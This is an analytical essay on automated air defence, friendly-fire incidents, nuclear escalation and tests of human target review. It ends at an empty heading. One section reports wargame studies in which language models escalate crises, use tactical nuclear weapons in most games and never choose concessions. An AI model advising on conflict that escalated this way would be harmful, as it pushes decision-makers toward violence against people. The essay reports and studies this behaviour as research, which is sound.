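The crew finishes classifying the faster missile just after the last chance to fire at it. If software tracks and classifies the missile in five seconds, the crew has about 19 seconds to decide. If ten such missiles arrive together, the crew has less than two seconds for each, and no time left for a second shot if the first misses.

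Automatic fire came first in missile defence for two reasons. A ship's crew that takes too long to respond may lose the ship, whereas a headquarters that is slow to approve a strike on a rocket launcher usually misses only the chance to hit it. It is also easier to write a rule that identifies a fast object heading straight for a warship than one that identifies a vehicle parked under trees.

### How crews choose a mode

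Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that crews using automatic mode can still abort the missile in flight but have few other chances to influence an engagement. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

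Aegis, the radar, computer and missile system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, offers finer control. The crew can order each launch, let the computer prepare an engagement for approval, or enter conditions under which the system fires by itself. A captain might allow automatic fire at fast, low objects from one direction and keep every other firing decision. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence, can search, track and fire by itself or wait for an operator's command. Its range is only about 1.5 kilometres, a distance the slower missile in the table covers in five seconds. The Army protects bases with a land version called C-RAM.

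The use of Patriot's automatic mode has depended on the expected threat. Its automatic logic came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode, though the mode remained available for extreme cases in a war with the Soviet Union. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because engagements with Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it came to rely on that mode.

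### USS Vincennes: correct data, misread

The deadliest mistake by an Aegis ship was a human decision. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had judged the aircraft to be a threat. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

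The correct information was on the ship's screens. Some of the crew also reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the data tapes show the airliner sending a civilian code throughout. The crew of the Sides, a nearby US warship, judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer, repeated the misreading in the first public account, describing a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour. Investigators later concluded that it was climbing and flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

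Rogers had little time, because the airliner was nine miles away when he fired and could have reached the ship in 68 to 81 seconds at the speed investigators established. But a computer programmed to fire only at fast, descending objects would probably not have fired at the airliner, because the data correctly showed that it did not fit that description. The case is therefore evidence against assuming that a human decision is always safer.

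Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. No one faced discipline. The promised display changes suggest that "human error" was an incomplete explanation, since a poor screen can make a crew under stress more likely to misread a correct number.

### Patriot in 2003: wrong classifications, trusted crews

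During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the computer misidentified the aircraft and the crew trusted it. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

After that loss, commanders wanted a human check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.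 The human check failed because the tactical director did not know, or had forgotten, which mode the batteries were in.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, considers that unfair and blames years of earlier decisions. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley reports that crew training did not cover these warnings. Units practised rote drills, put inexperienced people in key posts and developed a culture of "trusting the system without question".

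The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the same war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But those engagements took place among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, suited to heavy missile attack, was a poor match for airspace with so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft.

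US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, and two of these (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. The error rate looks much lower, at about one in 20,000, when the two losses are measured against the 41,000 flights. In an attack by 900 missiles, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. Commanders therefore have to set the mode by the number of friendly and civilian aircraft in the sky as well as by the speed of the threat.

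The board also found that "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be left largely on its own. The board wanted better identification, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) went further and recommended operating Patriot manually.

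Hawley doubts that more operator control is enough. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked him how to keep people vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. Hawley answers that people are bad at that kind of monitoring, and that a badly trained crew adds almost nothing to the automatic weapon it supervises. The Pentagon had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but in his experience the mere presence of someone at the console was often enough to satisfy that rule. He compares the rule to the one now in Directive 3000.09.

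After the second shoot-down, the Air Force restored control from above by barring Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can obtain that permission, so the rule effectively ended Patriot's role in the fighting. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### USS Gettysburg: a captain with a false picture

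In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Within about a minute, it fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

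The crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, although it was in charge of the group's air defence.

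Navy investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given the information he had. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. Observers on the Gettysburg thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and other sailors failed to correct the captain's understanding of the situation. Aboard the carrier, the first sign of serious trouble came when the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

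The lawyer's part shows that having more people look at a target can help, but only if someone acts on what they notice. Five minutes is also a very long time in a fight where the two launches came a minute apart. The Navy relieved the captain and has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, because the IFF problem affected other ships too. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts more weight on human causes, citing too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up.

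### Three jets over Kuwait in 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026, on the third day of its war with Iran. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might otherwise suggest a missile battery firing automatically.

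A later press account, Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says a single pilot fired three missiles. Iranian drones were attacking, Kuwaiti forces were on their highest alert, and somebody had declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots claim to have caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait, though they have an obvious interest in taking the credit. If the press account is right, the pilot acted on a wrong label from other people, much as the Patriot crews acted on one from a computer.

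### A hundred drones, a hundred decisions

In Breaking Defense, General Murray described a situation in which human control would be harder. A swarm of 100 or more drones flies in low and jams the defenders' sensors, so nobody detects it until the last moment. He asked whether a person could choose which drones to engage first and make 100 separate decisions, and whether that was necessary when the targets carry no people.

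If the drones fly at 50 metres a second and the crew detects them at 5 kilometres, they arrive in 100 seconds. One operator would have a second for each drone. Ten operators would have ten seconds each, if no two chose the same drone. People could hardly choose targets this fast, and the time they spent choosing would delay the guns. Despite his warnings about Patriot, Hawley also accepts a high level of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack. He argues that a crew can be overwhelmed if it trusts the system too little, although too much trust can lead it to kill friendly forces.

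A commander can still make one decision for the whole swarm. After controllers have moved friendly aircraft elsewhere, he might allow automatic fire in one sector, below a set height, for the next five minutes. The human check then comes before the attack, when there is time for it.

Murray's second question, whether the decisions are necessary, has a less comfortable answer. Most of the moral objection to automatic fire disappears if the target is unmanned, but somebody has to know that it is. In 2003 a Patriot system classified a Tornado with two men aboard as a missile. Drones can be harder than missiles to tell apart from crewed aircraft, because a drone at 50 metres a second flies about as fast as a helicopter. Missed shots and falling wreckage also matter more over a town than over the sea.

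### The 2026 counter-drone memoranda

Hegseth signed a memorandum on drone defence on 28 September 2026, and the Pentagon published it on 2 October. The memo speeds up the approval and fielding of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon said the memo does not change existing rules on how forces use such equipment in operations. It therefore gives no new permission for automatic fire.

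The changes apply to the reviews and approvals a weapon needs before it reaches its users. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) notes in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that reviewers must treat delay itself as an operational risk.

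A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, mainly changed how legal reviews are routed through the Pentagon. It removed references to a deputy general counsel for certain weapons programs and required offices to send completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes no change to the rules on firing. Smith (2026) reports that separate guidance in January expanded, within existing law, what commanders of bases in the United States may do about drones.

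The memo tells officials to use another service's documents to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. Faster reviews could save lives if working defences are awaiting approval, but officials may treat two uses as the same when the surroundings differ. Patriot's automatic logic had suited Safeguard but became dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft. A gun tested against drones over an empty range may likewise need a fresh review before it defends a base beside a civilian airport, even though the drones are identical.

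### How far the argument reaches strikes on the ground

Much of the case for automatic fire depends on conditions that strikes on ground targets seldom meet. Speed and course help identify an incoming missile but not a parked launcher, and the staff usually has time to look at the launcher at least once more.

Friendly aircraft carry transponders and can use agreed corridors, yet identification still failed in 2003 and 2024. Civilians in a town have no transponders or agreed routes. A rule that misidentifies one harmless object in 20,000 as a target would produce about five mistakes if applied once to each of 100,000 people and vehicles in a district.

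Counterfire is the mission most like missile defence. Radar can trace shells back to the gun that fired them, the gun is already attacking, and soldiers may die with every minute of delay. These are reasons to automate the tracking and the preparation of the return shot. But the enemy gun has a crew, so Murray's argument about unmanned targets does not apply, and the radar can't show whether civilians live near the gun.

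Commanders who approve ground targets in advance, by class or by area, can learn from air defence that everyone who can start or stop the fire has to know whether the permission is in force and when it ends. In 2003 one air defence officer's mistake about the system's mode was enough to turn an order to get ready into a launch.

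## Targets that need more approval in a war between nuclear powers

As fighting intensifies, commanders usually delegate approval to lower ranks. Against an enemy with nuclear weapons, some decisions may have to go to higher ranks instead. A colonel can judge whether a radar is a lawful target and whether anyone lives beside it, but he is poorly placed to judge whether the enemy's leaders will see its loss as the start of a nuclear attack.

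### Limited war and its rules

Captain Peter Konchak, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) that rules of engagement would matter a great deal in a war with Russia or China. Such a war could end in a nuclear exchange that no gain would justify, so he expects both governments to fight for limited aims and with less than their full strength. To do that, they need rules of engagement to control where their forces attack and what they hit.

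The restrictions Pede complained about, such as limits on expected civilian deaths, protect people near the target. A ban on striking the enemy's territory protects everyone who would suffer if the war spread, including the attacker's own population. In a large war, an army could relax its limits on civilian deaths and still need more restrictions to keep the war from spreading.

*Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), a wargame report from CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a war between nuclear powers as an "intra-war deterrence campaign". During the fighting, each side tries to discourage the other from escalating, give it reasons to de-escalate, and end the war on terms that will last. A strike that destroys its target can therefore still fail if it persuades the enemy's leaders that they have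 nothing left to lose.

Konchak sees the same caution in Ukraine. Russia says the Western states arming Ukraine are at war with it, but when he wrote in April 2024, it had attacked their supply routes on NATO territory only through sabotage, not conventional strikes. He also thinks US forces would most probably support an ally and take at most a highly limited part in the combat. Much of his forecast depends on that assumption, which fits Ukraine better than a war over Taiwan, where American ships might be under attack from the first day.

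### Korea, Vietnam and the effect of heavy losses

American forces fought under such limits in Korea. From the start of the war in 1950, orders from President Harry Truman and the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbade the theatre commander, General Douglas MacArthur, to bomb Chinese territory. Other orders told him what to do if major Soviet units openly joined the fighting. The ban held even after Chinese armies entered the war and drove US forces back, and while enemy fighters were flying from airfields just across the border. In April 1951 Truman dismissed MacArthur, who had publicly pressed for a wider war.

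During the bombing campaign called Rolling Thunder, US forces needed approval from their commander in the Pacific or the president to attack North Vietnamese ports, railways and fuel depots. The limits lasted for years. In 1972, after North Vietnam invaded the South with the help of Soviet supplies, President Richard Nixon removed many of them. He also approved the mining of the North's main ports, which threatened Soviet merchant ships.

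Nixon's decision supports the main objection to Konchak's argument, that such limits would not survive heavy losses. A president who had just lost an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard would be under enormous pressure to strike the base that launched the missiles. Korea is evidence against the objection, since the ban outlasted severe defeats. But neither war was an open fight between nuclear powers. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, North Vietnam never had any, and Soviet troops took part only covertly. India and Pakistan did fight each other directly in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. India barred its air force from crossing the line that divides Kashmir, and the limit held, but the war stayed small.

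Even when a limit is lifted, the rules can still control who lifts it, as they did in 1972. The president decided to threaten Soviet shipping after weighing the risk, and a local commander whose battle was going badly could not have made that decision on his own.

### Targets with a conventional and a nuclear use

Some of the most useful targets in a conventional battle also belong to the enemy's nuclear forces, or help to warn and command them.

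| Target | Why a commander would strike it | What the enemy's leaders may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Missile brigade with conventional and nuclear warheads | Its missiles threaten air bases and ships | Losing part of the nuclear force |
| Shared command post | It directs the conventional battle | Losing the means to order retaliation |
| Early-warning radar | It helps to defend against aircraft and missiles | Not seeing a nuclear attack in time |
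| Satellite | It finds ships and relays orders | Losing warning and communications together |
| Air base or port on home territory | Aircraft and ships operate from it | A war that no longer has geographical limits |

In *Get Ready for the New Rules of War in the Indo-Pacific*, Kraska and Logan (2025) count China's DF-21 and DF-26 missiles among the main threats to American air bases and carriers. Both missiles move around the mainland on trucks. The DF-21 comes in conventional and nuclear versions, and the DF-26 can carry either kind of warhead. A staff defending a carrier has strong reason to strike the launchers but may be unable to tell whether the missiles on them are nuclear.

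Better detection makes this problem worse. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that specialists convened by RAND, a US research organisation, worried that faster analysis and more sensors could convince a country that its nuclear forces were vulnerable. Mobile launchers survive mainly by hiding. Software that finds conventional launchers under trees will also find nuclear ones, so the enemy may fear for all its launchers even if the attacker wants to destroy only those that threaten ships.

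The United States also has shared targets. It operates two missile-tracking radars in Japan, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* cites credible media reports that their data also helps to defend the American homeland. A Chinese officer might want to destroy the radars only to help his missiles reach bases in Japan, but officials in Washington would still have to ask why they had lost part of their homeland defence.

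A strike on nuclear forces does not always lead to escalation. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than a hundred drones smuggled into Russia on trucks. Kraska and Logan note that, if Kyiv's claims are correct, the attack disabled 34 per cent of the aircraft that carry Russia's strategic cruise missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has none, so Russian leaders had no reason to mistake the drones for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. They would have found the same raid by the United States much harder to interpret.

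Other targets may need higher approval because attacking them could bring new countries into the war. Kraska and Logan discuss container ships that secretly carry Chinese missiles. One might fly Panama's flag and have a Korean master and a crew from India, the Philippines and Ukraine. In their reading of naval law, a single offensive missile makes the whole ship a lawful target, and the people aboard do not count in the proportionality judgement. The commander would thus face fewer legal limits than on land, while the political risk would be greater. They point out that he does not have to attack. He could have the ship searched, or a government could persuade the port to keep it from sailing.

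### How a sound strike can look like a disarming attack

In a hypothetical case, an enemy has 100 mobile launchers that look alike, 30 of them with nuclear warheads. American forces destroy 40 over two nights to protect their ships. If the nuclear launchers are spread evenly among the 100, about 12 of the 40 destroyed have nuclear warheads. The Americans also destroy the command post that controls the launchers and a coastal radar that guides the air defences. Every strike passes the usual checks, because each target is helping to attack American ships or aircraft and no civilians are nearby.

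The enemy's leaders know only that they have lost 12 of their 30 nuclear launchers, can't reach the crews of the other 18, and can no longer see missiles coming from the sea. A disarming attack, which aims to destroy nuclear weapons before their owner can fire them, would begin in much the same way. If the leaders wait to find out whether they are under such an attack, they may have fewer launchers left to fire.

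The collateral damage estimate does not measure this danger. For a radar on an empty hill, the expected number of civilian deaths is zero, so a junior commander can approve the strike even under the strictest casualty cut-off. To send the decision higher, the rules of engagement have to name the type of target or the area. Somebody also has to know what else the radar does. The people most likely to know work in the outside agencies that vet intelligence, and jamming may cut the staff off from them.

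Waiting for higher approval can let a target escape. A launcher that stays in place for ten minutes will probably be gone before the president answers, and it may sink a ship from its next position. Leaders can settle some cases in advance. For example, they can let a commander strike any launcher that is preparing to fire at his ships, but keep the decision on launchers that are hiding. How well this works depends on how reliably his staff can tell the two apart.

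### When both sides decide faster

In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) counts delay, bureaucratic friction and political oversight among the natural limits on the use of force. When one side removes delay, the other also has less time. Suppose a missile hits a coastal radar, and Washington needs 15 minutes to agree on and send a message that the strike was limited. The enemy's leaders can read the message before choosing a response if they take 30 minutes to decide, but not if they have cut their procedure to ten.

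American planners who know about the ten-minute procedure have to assume that a counter-attack may be coming by 10.10. This gives them a reason to prepare the next strike, or even launch it, before then. The enemy may detect the preparations and shorten his own procedure again. Both sides also lose time they could use to find a mistake. If a staff discovers at 10.12 that its missile hit the wrong radar, its explanation comes too late to prevent a counter-attack at 10.10.

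A nuclear war could start even if people make all these decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but warns that machine speed, miscalculation and arms racing could make human leaders more likely to choose war. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that new technologies usually enable a failure of deterrence without being its main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several of them aggravate older sources of conflict. Faster software would therefore be most dangerous in a crisis that was already severe.

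### Wargames with human players

No war between great nuclear powers has tested these arguments, so researchers use wargames. For its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND ran a game in which China was the strongest power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The first human deaths in the game raised the tension sharply. The report also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

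A single exploratory game can show that such a spiral is conceivable, but not how likely it is. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 attempt at a controlled test. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional nuclear state. Researchers told some of them how much AI the rival had and left the others uncertain. In the first round, this made no statistically significant difference to how the players responded, and more than 60 per cent in each group combined military, diplomatic or other measures. But with only about 15 people in each group, the test could have detected only a large difference. It also did not test the effect of giving players less time to decide.

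Later in the CSIS game, the rival struck early-warning radars and satellites. The study concludes that states will have to attack each other's military networks without blinding a nuclear opponent. It cites the Soviet "dead hand", an automated system for launching nuclear weapons after an attack, as an example of what a blinded state might set off.

The experiment most relevant to people who write rules of engagement is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams recommended rules for a new AI weapon. The scenario placed a US carrier group among small boats of China's maritime militia near Taiwan. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference significantly affected the teams' choices. Each combination had only about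 12 teams, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that people may not tighten control of a weapon when they learn that it is unreliable.

In the second part, the president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. After the accident, 65 per cent of the teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions in the first part chose aggressive ones, compared with 94 per cent of the teams that had been aggressive from the start.

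### Language models in simulated crises

Lamparth and colleagues also gave their scenario to three versions of the language model behind ChatGPT. Each model simulated a team's discussion and then chose its actions. The oldest, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon work fully automatically. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, and describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

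In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games over 329 turns. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

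Time limits mattered most for GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. The games also included accidents, in which a random rule occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into an all-out nuclear war.

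Earlier experiments found less extreme behaviour. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), all the models tended to escalate at the beginning, but by very different amounts. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 by the end, while Claude 2.0's rose from about 2 to 4. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions in that study were more common than escalatory ones, and the nuclear attacks were rare outliers. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation in another study's game with two simple changes that needed no technical work on the model.

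If such small changes matter so much, a game's results partly reflect its instructions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that the models escalate because they have learned from books about threats and resolve, and from official statements meant to sound threatening. Much less has been published on how to accept defeat. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results matter more for staffs that ask a model to suggest courses of action, since a hurried officer may choose from a list on which every option is a form of pressure.

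Games with human players have different weaknesses. The players know that nobody will die, and in the CSIS and Taiwan games the designers had fixed the other side's moves in advance, whereas a real enemy might have backed down.

### Whether China and Russia will drop their own checks

Americans who want faster approval often assume that the adversary will remove its human checks and win by acting faster. *China's Intelligentized Maritime Strategy* (Clark, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It describes a Chinese network of seabed sensors, unmanned vehicles and AI in the South China Sea that is meant to shorten decision time, although humans could still make the decisions.

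China's official position leaves it considerable freedom to use autonomous weapons. At UN talks it has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started, so the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch. China has also said at the talks that weapons should stay under human control, and in November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese military pairs its commanders with political officers and expects Communist Party committees to make major decisions. This makes broad delegation to junior officers less likely, though leaders who distrust those officers might still trust software that they control themselves.

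Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons and holds that each state should choose its own form of human control. Under its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. The conditions for use include an attack, nuclear or not, on important state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. An American conventional strike on a Russian early-warning radar could meet that condition, though public doctrine is partly a threat and Russia might not act on it.

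American plans can look just as alarming to China. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend the island when jamming cuts off communication. A Chinese planner could cite it as proof that the Americans will remove human checks first.

Even if the adversary drops its checks, the United States need not do the same for every target. Suppose one American strike in 50 would hit a shared target by mistake, and the enemy would take one such mistake in five for a disarming attack. Suppose also that a second look on either side catches four errors out of five, independently of the other. With both second looks in place, one strike in 6,250 causes a false alarm. If the enemy drops its second look, one in 1,250 does, and if the Americans then drop theirs too, one in 250 does. The American check therefore prevents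 five times as many false alarms when the enemy has no check of its own. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a disaster requires a mistake on both sides. This is no reason to delay shooting down an incoming missile, but a strike on an early-warning radar can usually wait an hour for a second look because the radar will still be there.

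## Testing whether the remaining human check works

A second review of a proposed strike on an early-warning radar prevents a disaster only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and stop the strike. A signature on the approval is weak evidence that the reviewer could do either, because someone can sign without opening the file.

### Five conditions and how to observe them

A reviewer can catch an error only if he has information that doesn't come from the work he is checking, enough time to use it and the competence to judge it. He also needs the power to refuse, and he must be able to use it without damaging his career. A check that lacks any one of these can fail even if the rest are in place. For example, an excellent analyst with an hour to spare won't discover that a depot has become a clinic if the building is still listed as a depot in her only file.

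An inspector can look for evidence of each condition.

| Condition | What to look at | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The sources behind each approval, and their dates | The reviewer opened only the file that the nominating analyst had used |
| Enough time | Seconds per decision, sorted by type of target | An apartment block gets no longer than an empty field |
| Competence | Errors planted in exercises, mixed with sound targets | The reviewer misses most of the errors, or refuses sound targets about as often |
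| Power to refuse | The refusal rate, and what happened after each refusal | Nobody ever refuses, or units ask another approver until one agrees |
| No penalty for refusing | Later appraisals and postings, and the paperwork for each answer | An approval takes one click and a refusal takes a page |

Average times can mislead, because a cell with an average of 72 seconds per target may sensibly spend most of its time on the targets near homes. If no one logs the time for each target, people have to argue about it afterwards, as they have about how long Israeli officers spent on targets in Gaza.

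Penalties are the hardest condition to observe, because a commander rarely records that he reassigned an officer for refusing too many strikes. Paperwork requirements are easier to inspect. The Pentagon's counter-drone memo of September 2026 requires anyone who rejects a request to approve equipment to sign an explanation. A similar rule for strikes would give a tired reviewer a small reason to approve every doubtful case, unless approvals also required an explanation.

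### A thousand targets, fifty of them wrong

In an invented example, a staff nominates 1,000 targets, and 50 are wrong. Each reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors that reach them. One reviewer stops 30 wrong targets and lets 20 through. If a second reviewer works from different information, 8 remain, and a third such reviewer leaves about 3.

Now suppose the first reviewer missed the 20 errors because the record is out of date. It lists the clinic as a depot, and nothing else in it looks odd. Everyone who reads that record will approve the clinic as a target, so adding reviewers won't catch any of the 20 errors.

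A real list would probably contain both errors that the record doesn't show and errors that the first reviewer overlooked. If a list of 20 has 10 of each, another reader of the same record will catch 6 of the overlooked ones.

| Wrong targets still on the list | After one check | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check has its own information | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Half of the remaining errors are invisible in a shared record | 20 | 14 | 12 |
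| All of the remaining errors are invisible in a shared record | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the mixed case, two more readers of the old record leave 12 wrong targets. One person who looks at a photograph taken that morning would leave 8, if he also catches 60 per cent of them. A commander short of people should therefore assign them to check new information before adding more approvers.

Extra reviewers will also reject some sound targets. If three reviewers in a row each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the sound targets that reach them, they will discard about 135 of the 950, and some of those will be launchers that go on firing.

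The example also shows that a refusal rate proves little about how well a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who refuses 30 wrong targets out of 1,000 has a refusal rate of 3 per cent. One who refuses 30 targets at random has the same rate, but on average he stops only one or two of the wrong ones. A rate near zero is more informative, because if later investigations keep finding errors in a list that a reviewer approved in full, his check is adding almost nothing.

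### Planting errors in an exercise

Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches requires knowing which targets are wrong. In an exercise, an inspector can plant errors in some of the files. He might move a set of coordinates by 200 metres, swap a recent picture for one three years old, or put a school where the record shows a workshop. The reviewers know he may plant errors, but not how often or where.

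Some of the planted errors should be visible in the file, and others only in a source outside it. A reviewer who catches the first kind and none of the second may be competent but lack access to outside sources, in which case more training would not help.

A small test can mislead the inspector. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors will usually find between 8 and 16 of 20 planted errors, and one who catches 40 per cent will usually find between 4 and 12, so a score of 10 could come from either. With 100 planted errors, the two ranges barely overlap. But if only one file in 20 is wrong, as in the invented list, a test with 100 errors requires 2,000 files. One reviewer would need 40 hours to check them at 72 seconds each.

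The inspector could save time by planting errors in half the files, but that would change how the reviewers behave. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people followed bad advice more often when their software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers who see an error in every other file stay suspicious, so they will do better in the test than in a war, where they may approve 19 good targets before a bad one appears. The finding also suggests that reviewers may get worse as an army's software improves. Planting errors regularly might help to keep them alert.

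The test should also run at the speed the staff expects in battle, and late in a shift as well as early. In a real operation, planting a false target is dangerous unless something stops it from reaching a gun. A safer method is to pick 50 approved targets at random and have a separate team review them with plenty of time. Its findings may come too late to affect those strikes, but they show how well the staff is checking targets while the campaign is still under way.

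### How cadets and civilians used AI advice

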